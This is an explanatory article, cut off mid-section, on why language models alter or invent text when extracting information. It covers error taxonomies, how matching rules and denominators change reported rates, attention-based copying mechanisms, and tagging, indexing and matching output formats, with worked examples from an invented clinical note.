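# Invented and altered text in information extraction by language models: exact source spans, source matching and error rates

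## What can go wrong when a language model extracts text from a document?

Information extraction means finding specified items in a document, such as names, dates, relations or quotations, and returning them in a structured form, usually a table or a set of labelled fields. The items must come from the text of that document, called the source document. Medical researchers use extraction to turn hospital letters into tables, and lawyers use it to collect hearing dates and judges' names from case files. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) converted 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables for about €1,895 in model fees. Nobody checks that many rows against their sources, so users have to rely on error rates measured on a sample.

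Earlier extraction software marked words in the document. Large language models, which now do much of this work, write their answers instead. An answer can copy the document's text exactly, reword it, or add something that is not in the document.

### Labelling the input and writing an answer

A labelling system assigns a label to every token in the document. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a piece of a word. These systems are usually built on BERT, a 2018 language model that encodes text but does not generate it. In one common scheme, B marks the beginning of an item, I its continuation and O everything outside. The words "Started metoprolol 25 mg" would then receive the labels O, B-drug, B-dose and I-dose. A program converts each labelled stretch into a span, a continuous piece of the source document defined by its start and end positions. Such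 a system can select the wrong words or give the right words the wrong label, but it cannot return a string that is absent from the document, because every span is taken from the document itself.

A generative model receives the document and an instruction, then writes its answer one token at a time. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) note in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that these models have no explicit mechanism for referring to parts of their input. When asked for the drug named in a document, a model generates the word "metoprolol" anew, and ordinary generation does not link that word to a place in the document.

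A generative model can also reach its output limit before it has written out every item. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) compared two BERT labellers with nine generative models, all trained on the task, on 433 sentences from Japanese case reports. With answers capped at 900 tokens, each generative model reached the cap on 79 to 87 sentences, which held about half of all the items to be found. The eight larger generative models scored slightly below both labellers under that cap, but above both once Han and colleagues raised it.

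Language models can invent text during extraction, but they don't necessarily do so often. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) trained LLaMA3.1-8B, a small open model, to mark names in news sentences and then sorted its errors. None of the errors was text that was absent from the input. Wrong labels made up 38.2% of the errors, and labels on words that should have had none made up another 25.2%. Omissions made up only 13.7%, compared with 45.5% for a BERT-based system on the same data. These figures are shares of each system's errors, not error rates. The LLaMA model also had thousands of training examples and worked on one sentence at a time, which is easier than extracting text from a long document with only a prompt.

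### One note, six outcomes

An invented clinical note can illustrate the main possibilities:

> Seen 3 Oct 2025. Started metoprolol 25 mg b.i.d. for AFib. Mother had a stroke.

Metoprolol slows the heart, "b.i.d." is the prescriber's abbreviation for twice a day, and AFib is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

| Outcome | Returned value | Relation to the note |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Drug: metoprolol | Verbatim, meaning identical character for character |
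| Normalised value | Visit date: 2025-10-03 | The same date in a standard form |
| Paraphrased value | Frequency: twice daily | The meaning of "b.i.d." in other words |
| Invented value | Drug: warfarin | No basis in the note |
| Wrong role | Patient's condition: stroke | Verbatim, but the stroke was the mother's |
| Wrong occurrence | Dose: 25, at characters 14–15 | Those characters belong to "2025"; the dose is at 37–38 |

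Users often want normalised values. In *SafePassage*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) had models return dates as separate year, month and day fields, which later software can use directly. But a plain text search for "2025-10-03" finds nothing in the source note, although the value is right.

Paraphrases range from harmless to damaging. In *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition*, Nghiem, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) extracted symptoms from 24 medical notes. Their pipeline returned "concerns about her skin" as "skin concerns", which keeps the meaning, but it shortened "darkening of the skin or eyes" to "darkening of the eyes", which omits the skin. The doctors who checked the discharge summaries for Schwethelm and colleagues had a separate label for items worded like the source but different in meaning. In one such case, a calcium prescription listed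 1,250 mg in brackets after the 500 mg strength, and the model recorded 1,250 mg as the dose.

Invented values tend to be plausible. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is a common treatment for atrial fibrillation, so a reader might well not notice that a model had invented it. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model that returned "hypertension" because of one high blood-pressure reading, in a note that never mentions the condition. Models tested by Nghiem and colleagues returned fever, headache and back pain from a passage that listed only nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea, all of them as absent.

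A model can also add invented details to information that is in the source. In the discharge summaries, "Stents x2" became "Coronary Artery Stents", although the source does not give the location. *Kastor* (Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "abusive completion" for such cases, for example when a model returns a full date but the text supports only a year.

The broader literature on hallucination, the usual word for unfounded model output, classifies errors differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which cannot be verified from the source. Warfarin in the example is extrinsic. It might be true, since another doctor may have prescribed it, but it is still an extraction error because the task was to report what is in the note.

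Text assigned the wrong role is harder to catch than invented text, because a search for the returned string finds it in the document. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* describes an error much like the mother's stroke, in which models produced false positives from sentences where a patient denies a family history of heart disease but reports a grandfather's heart attack. A search also misses dropped negations. *CuraView* (2026) lists the change from "no history of diabetes" to "history of diabetes" among its dangerous errors, and the shorter phrase appears verbatim inside the longer one.

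In tests by Han and colleagues, the medical model Med42-70B correctly found and labelled 92% of 2,318 findings about the patient but only 41% of 155 findings about other people. The figures do not separate the missing findings it assigned to the patient from those it left out, and rare categories are also harder in general. A BERT labeller, which marks words in the text, scored even lower on other people's findings, so marking the source text does not prevent these errors.

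Matching a value to the wrong occurrence matters when someone traces the value back to its place in the document. "25" appears twice in the note, and a search that stops at the first match finds the one in the year. This does no harm if the user needs only the number. But if the note listed two drugs at 25 mg each, the same search would link the second drug's dose to the text about the first.

All six outcomes concern text that the model returned. A model can also leave out something it should have returned, and in the discharge summaries these omissions were the most common error. Across 13,744 item judgements on the output of two Gemini models, the doctors recorded 231 omissions, 157 wrong attributes (such as a one-time dose entered as daily), 42 altered meanings, 14 fabrications and 10 wrong boundaries. These totals count an error twice if two doctors flagged it.

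A "hallucination rate" for this system could be 0.1% if it covers only fabrications, 0.4% if it also covers altered meanings, or 3.3% if it covers every error. Researchers have not agreed on one set of error classes. *CuraView* uses seven, Zhan and colleagues use eight, Ringwald and colleagues use nine, and *MedError* sorts 1,187 clinical extraction errors into 25. A rate reported without its classes is close to meaningless, because it may count both a date converted to standard form and an invented drug.

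### Precision, recall and F1

Most evaluations compare the items a model returns with a reference, a list of correct items that people prepared. Suppose the reference for the note has six items: the visit date, metoprolol, 25 mg, b.i.d., AFib, and stroke as family history. A model returns seven: 2025-10-03, metoprolol, 25 mg, twice daily, AFib, warfarin, and stroke as the patient's own condition. A reader who accepts the rewritten date and frequency would count five of the seven as correct.

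Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, here 5/7 or 0.71. Warfarin and the misassigned stroke are the false positives that lower it. Recall is the share of reference items that the model found, here 5/6 or 0.83, since the family history is missing. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 0.77 for the note. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a model cannot score well by returning everything or by returning one safe item. F1 also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although wrongly adding warfarin to a medication list may have very different consequences from omitting a family history.

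Ordinary accuracy also counts true negatives, the items that a system correctly left out. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that true negatives have no meaning when the task is to extract everything present, so they calculate "accuracy" as the number of correct items divided by the sum of correct items, false positives and omissions.

### How the matching rule changes a rate

The count of five depended on a decision to accept "twice daily" for "b.i.d.". Software needs an explicit rule for such decisions, and the same seven items score differently under different rules:

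| Matching rule | Correct items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Dates normalised first | 4 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Dates and abbreviations normalised first | 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

A rule that compared strings and ignored the fields would accept the stroke as well and raise recall to 1.

Fuzzy matching accepts a passage whose similarity to the returned text exceeds a set threshold. It accepts "25mg" for "25 mg", but it does not match "twice daily" to "b.i.d.", because the two share almost no characters. A loose threshold would also accept "15 mg" for "25 mg", since four of the five characters are the same.

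Normalisation can also leave values mismatched. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) reports that 103 of 485 missed items were mismatched values. Temperature units caused systematic mismatches because the required output format and the reference encoded them differently.

Published scores can depend heavily on whether a model must give the correct position of the text it extracts. Zhan and colleagues asked LLaMA3.1-8B for each name, its label and its character positions. The output had an F1 score of 63.22 out of 100 when the positions had to be right and 92.64 when only the text and label did. Across the models and datasets they examined, 81% to 90% of the position errors were off by three characters or fewer, so the models had mostly found the right name but given a slightly wrong position.

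Semin and colleagues give partial credit for overlapping characters. If the reference is "metoprolol" and the model returns "metoprolol 25 mg", ten of the sixteen returned characters are correct and F1 is 0.77. The same answer gets no credit under exact matching but full credit under the relaxed rule of Han and colleagues, which counts a match when either string contains the other and the labels agree.

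### How the denominator changes a rate

Nghiem and colleagues report that Gemma3 27B, an open Google model, had an error rate of 23.9% under exact matching and 16.3% under relaxed matching, which accepts overlapping text of the right type. Of the 320 items the model returned, 44 were false positives under exact matching, including both rephrased and invented symptoms. Only 16 were false positives under relaxed matching, so the other 28 were rewordings or partial copies.

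The two percentages are defined as errors divided by the 340 annotated items, but the printed figures fit a denominator of 363, the sum of matches and errors. Dividing by 340 gives 25.6% and 17.4%. Dividing the false positives by the 320 returned items gives the share of returned items that are unmatched, which is 13.8% and 5.0%.

A system usually looks worse when errors are counted by document rather than by item, because one wrong item makes the whole document count as wrong. For past medical history, Schwethelm and colleagues found 95.2% of items correct but only 72.8% of cases free of error. The doctors judged about twelve items per case. If errors had occurred independently at that rate, little more than half of the cases would have been free of error, so the errors seem to cluster in certain notes. The item figure suits a researcher computing averages over many patients, while the case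 figure is more useful to a doctor who relies on one patient's record.

Excluding items from the denominator can affect the score more than either choice. The same doctors marked 551 of 2,281 discharge-medication items as ambiguous, and the reported accuracy of 97.2% excludes these. Counting them all as errors would lower it to about 74%. The exclusion is defensible because the disagreement mostly concerned notes with no drug strength, and the doctors agreed that the model had extracted everything present. Merging duplicates also changes the denominator. Han and colleagues counted repeated mentions within a sentence once, which reduced 15,119 mentions to 12,919 and meant that choosing the wrong occurrence did not affect the score.

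Some systems return a supporting quotation with each value, so errors can also be counted per quotation. An exact search of the document failed to find 5% to 10% of the quotations from even the best models that Barrow and colleagues tested. One model correctly returned 19 June 2013 as a hearing date, but its quotation left out the French word "l'audience", which appears between "hearing" and the date in the source. Scoring only the dates would count this answer as correct, even though its quotation is not verbatim.

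## Why do language models alter or invent text they were asked to copy?

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and usually writes the token with the highest score. Training raises the scores of tokens that are likely to come next in ordinary text. The model has no separate copy command, so when it quotes a document, the document's next token has to score highest at every step of the quotation.

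*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that neither this training nor the usual way of choosing tokens guarantees an exact copy, and that the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the text. If a model copied each token correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it would copy n tokens without a mistake with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.999, it would copy a ten-token prescription correctly 99% of the time, but a 1,000-token passage only 37%. The paper also suggests, plausibly but without experimental evidence, that training models to be helpful and concise may push them towards restructuring text instead of repeating it.

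### How attention copies text

Models learn to copy largely through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has many attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights.

An induction head continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it. Suppose a model is copying "metoprolol" from a note, reads the word as the tokens "met", "opro" and "lol", and has just written "met". The head attends to the token that followed "met" in the note, which raises the score of "opro". Once the model has written "opro", the head does the same for "lol". The head finds its place by matching what the model has just written, not by following a stored position in the document.

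In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads copy single tokens while others copy whole words by their meaning. To tell the two kinds apart, they gave models the same random tokens twice, then inserted the output of one head at a time into a run where the first sequence was different. Some heads raised the probability of the next random token. Others raised the probability of a later piece of a word, such as "ax" in "waxwing", which suggests that these heads carry information about the whole word.

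The team then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. Without its strongest token heads, Llama-2-7B failed to copy lists of nonsense tokens but still copied and translated English words. Disabling its strongest concept heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy exactly.

When 32 of its 1,024 heads were disabled, the model began to paraphrase sentences it had previously copied exactly. It changed "comments to his lines" to the more usual "comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as a one-line equivalent. So a model can keep the meaning of a passage while losing its wording. These are individual examples with no measured rate, and they do not show that an intact model paraphrases for the same reason. Disabling token heads had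 less clear effects in a fourth model, Pythia-6.9B.

A related experiment produced invented answers. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models a question that the sentence answered. They scored each attention head by the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied. A token counted as copied if the head put its greatest weight on that token while the model wrote it. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads.

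One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. The model mentioned the sandwich but not the park when some retrieval heads were disabled, and recommended the Golden Gate Bridge when all were disabled. Disabling random other heads had much less effect. Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions about recent news, which the model could not answer from its training. Disabling retrieval heads reduced F1 by 9.2% and 23.1%, while disabling random heads made no significant difference.

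Intact models sometimes failed too. When they invented an answer, their retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the input, which carries little information. The heads were active when the models returned the wrong passage, but they attended to the wrong part of the input. These observations fit the explanation, but only the disabling experiments test cause and effect.

Retrieval heads are only part of the mechanism. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the copying score can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning. *DySCO* (2026), a method that adjusts attention while a model writes, therefore selects heads by how much weight they give to the context in realistic tasks. Outside researchers cannot disable heads in closed models such as GPT-5.5, so the causal evidence comes from smaller open models.

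### When another token outscores the source

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how narrowly the source token wins or loses. They asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code, as well as random strings resembling security keys. At each step they calculated a margin:

margin = logit of the next source token − highest logit of any other token

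In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens scored far above their strongest rivals, while errors clustered where the scores were close. When the model substituted a wrong token, the source token usually scored just below its strongest rival. The next source token scored just above the alternative when the model copied past the end of the requested passage.

In one random key, the model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied the surrounding characters correctly. When copying from a scientific article, it stopped after the first sentence of a procedure, although the requested passage continued. The margin fell below zero at "Control", the first word of the next sentence.

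Zhang and colleagues then trained a small add-on, CopyGen, to adjust these margins without changing the model itself. Across three small open models and the four tasks, the average share of exactly correct answers rose from 51.9% to 70.3%. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 60.3% to 77.0%, but was only 60.5% without the margin adjustment. This is good experimental evidence that many copying errors occur when the model scores the correct token and a wrong one almost equally.

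Favouring the source by adding a constant to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three real-text tasks only from 58.0% to 59.5%, compared with 72.9% for the trained adjustment. A slip inside a passage and the true end of a passage can have similar margins but need opposite corrections.

Training the three models further, without CopyGen, raised their average to 91.3%, which shows that models can learn much of the skill, though some of the gain probably came from learning what each task required. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, reproduced 99.2% of the random keys but gave exactly correct answers on only 56.0% of the contract tasks, which also required it to select clauses and put them in a structured format. Its contract errors therefore probably have more to do with boundaries and formatting than with copying characters.

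### Repeated text and lost places

Copying by matching recent words to the source becomes unreliable when the same words occur there in several places. If a medication list has "25 mg b.i.d." under three drugs, those words do not identify which line comes next. A model could avoid the problem by tracking its position in the list, but this is harder to learn because the distance between a source token and its copy depends on the length of the text.

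In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately models copy strings of symbols. They built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of four to ten a's and b's, then changed some symbols at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were intact. In separate tests of five leading models, accuracy also fell as strings grew longer.

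Wen and colleagues propose that models mix copying by position with copying by local context. In a small model they trained, the attention weights showed both patterns, and some weight regularly went to wrong tokens near the right one. Large commercial models may work this way too, but that remains a conjecture.

Changing how a model represents positions does help. The same team trained two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, one with the standard numbering of tokens in a single line and one that gave each token a row and a column. After further training on short copying tasks, both were almost perfect at the 1K test length. At 4K, the standard version copied none of the strings correctly, while the row-and-column version copied 92% correctly.

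Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found a similar weakness with long runs of one letter. Leading models copied random strings almost perfectly but often wrote the wrong number of repeated letters. When asked to copy 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 models variously wrote too many, stopped early or returned nothing. Every position in such a run looks the same, so matching the previous letters doesn't show the model when to stop. Documents rarely contain such strings, so these results are better evidence of how copying works than of how often ordinary extraction fails.

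### Repairing typos and capitals

Suppose the doctor in the running example had typed "Started metoprlol 52 mg b.i.d." A model that corrects the drug name to "metoprolol" helps the reader, although a search of the note for that spelling will fail. If the model also changes 52 mg to the more usual 25 mg, it replaces the written dose with a guess, since the doctor might have meant 50 mg. The change also hides the error from a pharmacist who sees only the extracted text and would probably have asked about a dose of 52 mg.

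*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found experimental evidence that models repair misspellings internally. It identified attention heads and neurons (individual units inside a model's layers) that help the model recover the intended meaning of a misspelled word. Typo-related neurons in either the early or the late layers could be enough for this recovery. These findings concern how a model understands its input, but it is reasonable to infer that the same process puts the corrected spelling into a copied answer, since the usual spelling is also the more likely text.

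Semin and colleagues report, citing earlier studies, that models tend to fix typos, change capitals and correct false statements when copying. They did not measure this separately. Some changes to capitals are not repairs, such as the change from "IPv", a familiar string from internet addresses, to the less usual "Ipv".

There is less evidence on spacing and scanning errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test scanned documents, and their scoring ignored blank lines and spaces at the beginning or end of an answer. A model seems likely to make the same kind of repair when a scan reads "metopro1ol", with the digit 1 in place of an l.

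### When training knowledge overrides the document

In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models correct false statements in a text without being asked. They define "harmful factuality hallucination" as output that is true but contradicts the source. For example, if a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, a summary that calls him Chinese misreports the essay.

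The researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names of people, places and other entities in two ways. The first method used BERT, which represents each name as a list of numbers, or vector. They added random noise to the vector v:

v′ = v + αδ

Here δ is random noise from a standard normal distribution and α, usually 0.1, sets its strength. They then swapped in the vocabulary token whose vector was most similar to v′, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". For the second method, they asked a language model such as GPT-4o for a different name of the same type and similar length.

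Eight models then summarised each altered text or rephrased it "while preserving its meaning". A program counted a correction when an answer contained the original name but not the planted one. The table gives corrections as a percentage of all planted names.

| Model | Summary, noise | Summary, prompted | Rephrasing, noise | Rephrasing, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88 | 2.53 | 5.37 | 2.75 |
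| GPT-4o | 5.35 | 2.11 | 10.47 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81 | 1.51 | 2.39 | 1.52 |
| o1 | 3.88 | 1.91 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| o4-mini | 7.65 | 3.54 | 4.98 | 3.09 |
| Llama 8B | 4.78 | 1.86 | 5.44 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3B | 2.84 | 1.51 | 2.60 | 1.44 |
| Llama 1B | 1.88 | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.35 |

These percentages look low partly because summaries leave most names out. With the noise method, GPT-4o omitted 83% of the planted names from its summaries altogether. When it included a name in either form, it restored the original about 32% of the time, compared with 41% for o4-mini and 6% for Llama 1B.

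Larger models generally made more corrections, which fits the idea that they have more knowledge to override the text with. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and one of them, o4-mini, had the highest correction rate in both summary tests. The results therefore do not support Li and colleagues' description of reasoning models as more robust, at least as a general claim.

Correction seemed to depend heavily on a name's position in the text. GPT-4o's summaries corrected 11.8% of noise-planted names in the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% in the last quarter. Much of this gap arises because summaries tend to omit later details. Among names that appeared in the summaries, corrected or not, 41% of those from the first quarter and 21% of those from the last were corrected. In rephrasing, which keeps more of the text, GPT-4o corrected 18.0% of names in the first quarter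 and 13.7% in the last. Names central to the topic had the highest correction rate in summaries, at 20.5%. Stronger noise made little difference, and GPT-4.1's increase from 5.88% to 6.25% was not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues found a larger effect when they told models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge. Corrections in summaries of the noise-altered texts then fell by about half for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

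Some of the counted corrections may not have come from training knowledge. In a check on GPT-4o's summaries with prompted replacements, excluding names that occurred more than once reduced corrections in the first quarter from 4.39% to 1.67%. Li and colleagues label the altered occurrence in this check as the first, so the model could have copied the original name from later mentions if those were unchanged. Copying may not explain the whole drop, though, because repeated names are also more prominent.

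Question answering is closer to extraction. Li and colleagues gave models an altered text and asked them to choose between the original name and the planted one, using only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered text. GPT-4.1 chose the planted name, the right answer according to the altered text, 64% of the time with prompted replacements and 40% with noise. However, a language model had written the questions from the original text, so their wording may have contained clues to the original name.

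The experiment is fairly strong evidence that training knowledge can override a document, but it does not give an error rate for extraction. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the planted errors concerned entities with Wikipedia coverage. A model will not usually have learned a particular patient's dose in training, but it will have learned which doses are common. Whether that leads to the same kind of correction needs a separate test.

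### Hidden characters and positions

A model receives "metoprolol" as a few tokens, not as ten letters, so it has to learn indirectly which letters each token contains and how many. To report that the dose in the original note is at characters 37–38, it would have to add up the lengths of all preceding tokens. Semin and colleagues call such positions "informed guesses". They describe a study of propaganda in which researchers asked a model for character positions, got inaccurate ones and switched to searching the source for the text the model returned.

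Tokens are a likely cause of the position errors that Zhan, Wang and Huang found in LLaMA3.1-8B. This is an inference from how models read text, because their test did not compare different ways of dividing the same text into tokens.

Tokens can also complicate copying. A model may read "Hello" as one token but write it as "Hel" and "lo", so an exact copy of the characters may use different tokens. Zhang and colleagues treat "IPv" as one token in their analysis, so when the model changed it to "Ipv", it chose the wrong token rather than just getting one letter wrong.

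But hidden characters cannot explain every copying failure. Wen and colleagues chose symbols that each model encodes as single tokens for their tests with a's and b's, and the models still failed to track their position in the text.

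## How can a model be asked to show where its answer lies in the text?

A language model has no built-in way to point at its input, so a developer has to choose an output format that lets software locate each answer in the text. Semin and colleagues sort the formats in use into three families. In tagging, the model rewrites the whole input with marks around each span. In indexing, it gives the start and end positions of each span. In matching, it returns the text of each span, and software searches the source for that text.

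The table applies all three to one sentence from the invented note, "Started metoprolol 25 mg b.i.d. for AFib.", counting characters from 1.

| Format | Model's output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `Started <drug>metoprolol</drug> <dose>25 mg</dose> b.i.d. for AFib.` | The model changes the text while copying it |
| Indexing | `9–18 = drug, 20–24 = dose` | The positions are wrong |
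| Matching | `drug: "metoprolol", dose: "25 mg"` | The text is not in the source, or occurs there several times |

### How long the answer gets

A tagged answer grows with the document, because the model copies everything, including the parts that nobody asked about. The other two formats grow with the number of spans. For their own templates, Semin and colleagues calculate the length of an answer in characters:

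- Tagging: n + 28m
- Indexing: 17m
- Matching: 13 + m(29 + l)

Here n is the length of the input, m is the number of spans and l is their average length. The constants cover tags, labels and punctuation. For a 10,000-character hospital letter with 20 spans of ten characters each, the formulas give 10,560 characters for tagging, 340 for indexing and 793 for matching. A letter twice as long with the same 20 spans would nearly double the length of the tagged answer and leave the other two unchanged.

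*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) calls full tagging "prohibitively expensive" for long inputs. Tagging is probably also less accurate on long inputs, because the model has to copy the whole text, and Wen and colleagues found that models copy long strings of symbols less accurately than short ones.

A tagged answer can still be usable if the model makes a small copying error. The software that Semin and colleagues wrote removes the tags, counts the characters before each span and looks for the span's text at that position in the input. If the text there differs, it searches the whole input and takes the nearest occurrence. The software therefore still finds later spans when the model drops a comma early in the copy, and it usually picks the right occurrence of a repeated string. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translation errors in Chinese languages,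 also has the model write the tags and a program convert them into character positions.

### Why bare positions fail

Indexing gives the shortest answers, but it requires the model to count characters, which its input does not represent directly. Semin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to find errors in a Czech translation of "anatomically accurate green M&M". It marked a span that began at the first word and stopped four letters into "zelený", the word for green. Other answers gave positions beyond the end of the text.

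Models still do poorly at giving character positions after training on the task. Zhan and colleagues trained eight open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to use several output formats. On two datasets of names, their average F1 was 91.9 with bracketed tags, 91.2 when they returned each name with an occurrence number (1 for its first appearance, 2 for its second), and 53.9 with character positions. On two harder datasets, where one name can sit inside another, the averages were 82.9 with tags, 80.1 with occurrence numbers and 34.5 with character positions.

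A developer can instead write the positions into the input, so that the model reads them rather than counting. The Czech phrase then becomes "0::anatomicky 11::správný 19::zelený 26::M&M", where each number gives the position of the next word's first letter, counting from 0. With this input, GPT-5-mini correctly marked "správný", the word for "accurate". However, the numbers lengthen the input and interrupt the text that the model has to interpret.

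### How the formats compare

Semin and colleagues tested the formats on four tasks:

- finding names of people, organisations and places in 7,523 texts in 13 languages
- finding grammatical errors in 504 texts by learners of English
- finding errors in 867 translations from English into nine languages
- finding patterns in 1,000 random sequences of about 100 English words, for example every word followed by "dry" unless "house" comes before it

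They used four open models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral Small 24B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B) and the closed GPT-5-mini, and ran each setup with five random seeds. The score is an F1 that gives partial credit for overlapping characters if the label is right. The first number in each cell is for Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off, and the second is for GPT-5-mini.

| Format | Names | Grammar | Translation | Patterns |
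|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 / 74.3 | 27.2 / 37.4 | 10.2 / 12.2 | 40.2 / 73.0 |
| Indexing, bare | 19.1 / 38.3 | 10.4 / 7.7 | 7.5 / 8.0 | 34.1 / 48.8 |
| Indexing, positions inserted | 33.7 / 78.9 | 11.0 / 27.1 | 7.5 / 11.3 | 45.4 / 83.2 |
| Matching | 74.1 / 79.0 | 12.1 / 22.4 | 11.4 / 12.1 | 42.8 / 48.4 |
| Matching with occurrence number | 73.0 / 79.5 | 15.4 / 26.7 | 11.9 / 12.3 | 70.1 / 76.4 |

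Inserting position numbers into the text raised GPT-5-mini's score on names from 38.3 to 78.9, which is as good as matching. Qwen3-8B gained only 15 points and stayed far behind, so the benefit depends on how well the model can use the numbers. The numbers helped less on grammar and translation, and Semin and colleagues suggest that they make errors in the text harder to notice.

The occurrence number made the largest difference to matching, but only in the pattern task, which was designed so that the same string occurs many times. Without the number, the output doesn't identify which occurrence is meant. Adding it raised F1 by 25 points for Mistral and by 27 or 28 for Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini. Gemma reached 94.7 with the number and 39.4 without it, but the version without it also forced the answer into a fixed format. The number did not clearly help on names and translations, where spans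 are mostly unique. Most extraction resembles the names task more than the pattern task, though a medication list with "25 mg" on several lines is an exception.

Tagging was the best method on grammar for every open model. It scored 10 to 14 points higher than matching with an occurrence number even when the score ignored labels, probably because a model can tag a single wrong word but tends to return a whole phrase when asked for text. In the learners' texts, tagging marked 42 characters, matching 198 and the human reference 59. These figures seem to be totals per text, although Semin and colleagues describe them as average span lengths, because the reference has 14.1 spans per text of 4.2 characters each, which makes 59.

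Matching can also fail when the model makes small corrections to the text it copies. One French place name appeared in the data as "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and Llama 3.3 returned "Saint-Gaudens". An exact search for the returned name finds nothing, although the model identified the right place.

Letting a model reason before it answers can raise its scores considerably. Qwen3-8B's score for bare positions on names rose from 19.1 to 69.8, partly because it wrote out the characters one by one and numbered them. In the pattern task, the score for tagging rose from 40.2 to 89.4, and the score for inserted positions rose from 45.4 to 93.5. Reasoning takes far more output, and the model sometimes gave no answer because it was still counting when it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens.

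The scores varied little between seeds, with an average standard deviation of one point or less on each task. But each format had only one prompt template, so part of a gap between formats could come from the wording of the prompt, which changing the seed doesn't test. The translation task provides little evidence about formats, since every score in the table is below 13. The evidence against bare positions is strong, because Zhan and colleagues found the same weakness with different models and data. The choice between tagging and matching depends on the task. *Span Labeling with Decoder-Only Large Language Models* (Semin, 2026) compared seven methods on seven models and also found that no method was best overall.

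### What a prompt demanding exact text can achieve

When quotes are located by matching them to the source, the obvious remedy for altered text is to tell the model to copy exactly. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) tested how well this works in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* They gave models 186 pairs, each consisting of a Czech or Slovak claim and a text, and asked for the shortest passages that support the claim. The prompt allowed only passages that appear verbatim in the text, but no software enforced this rule.

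Mixtral 8x7B gave invalid answers for 61.8% of the 186 pairs, the highest rate of any model, and Qwen2.5 72B had the lowest rate. Larger models generally did better, though Llama 3.1 8B failed about as often as DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters. These rates count pairs, not passages, and may include badly formatted answers as well as altered quotations.

Excluding invalid answers can also distort other scores. The two models that agreed best with a human annotator had F1 scores of 55 and 56, compared with 48 between two humans. This comparison excludes every pair for which the model's answer was invalid, and Jarolím and colleagues note that those pairs may have been harder.

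A stronger model does not always copy more accurately. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to copy specified passages exactly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 97.4% of the computer code passages and 77.2% of those from scientific articles. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and older model, reproduced 65.5% of the code passages but 80.0% of the article passages.

An instruction to quote the source exactly makes the source's tokens more likely but does not rule out others. It is still worth including because it reduces alterations and gives software exact text to search for. That search is needed to identify the answers that broke the instruction, but a match proves only that the words are in the document. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) searched incident reports for every passage that a model quoted as evidence. It treats a match as proof that a reader can trace the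 passage, not that the passage supports the model's conclusion.

### Pointing to numbered sentences

A developer can avoid the copying problem by numbering the sentences before the model sees them:

> 1: Seen 3 Oct 2025.
> 2: Started metoprolol 25 mg b.i.d. for AFib.
> 3: Mother had a stroke.

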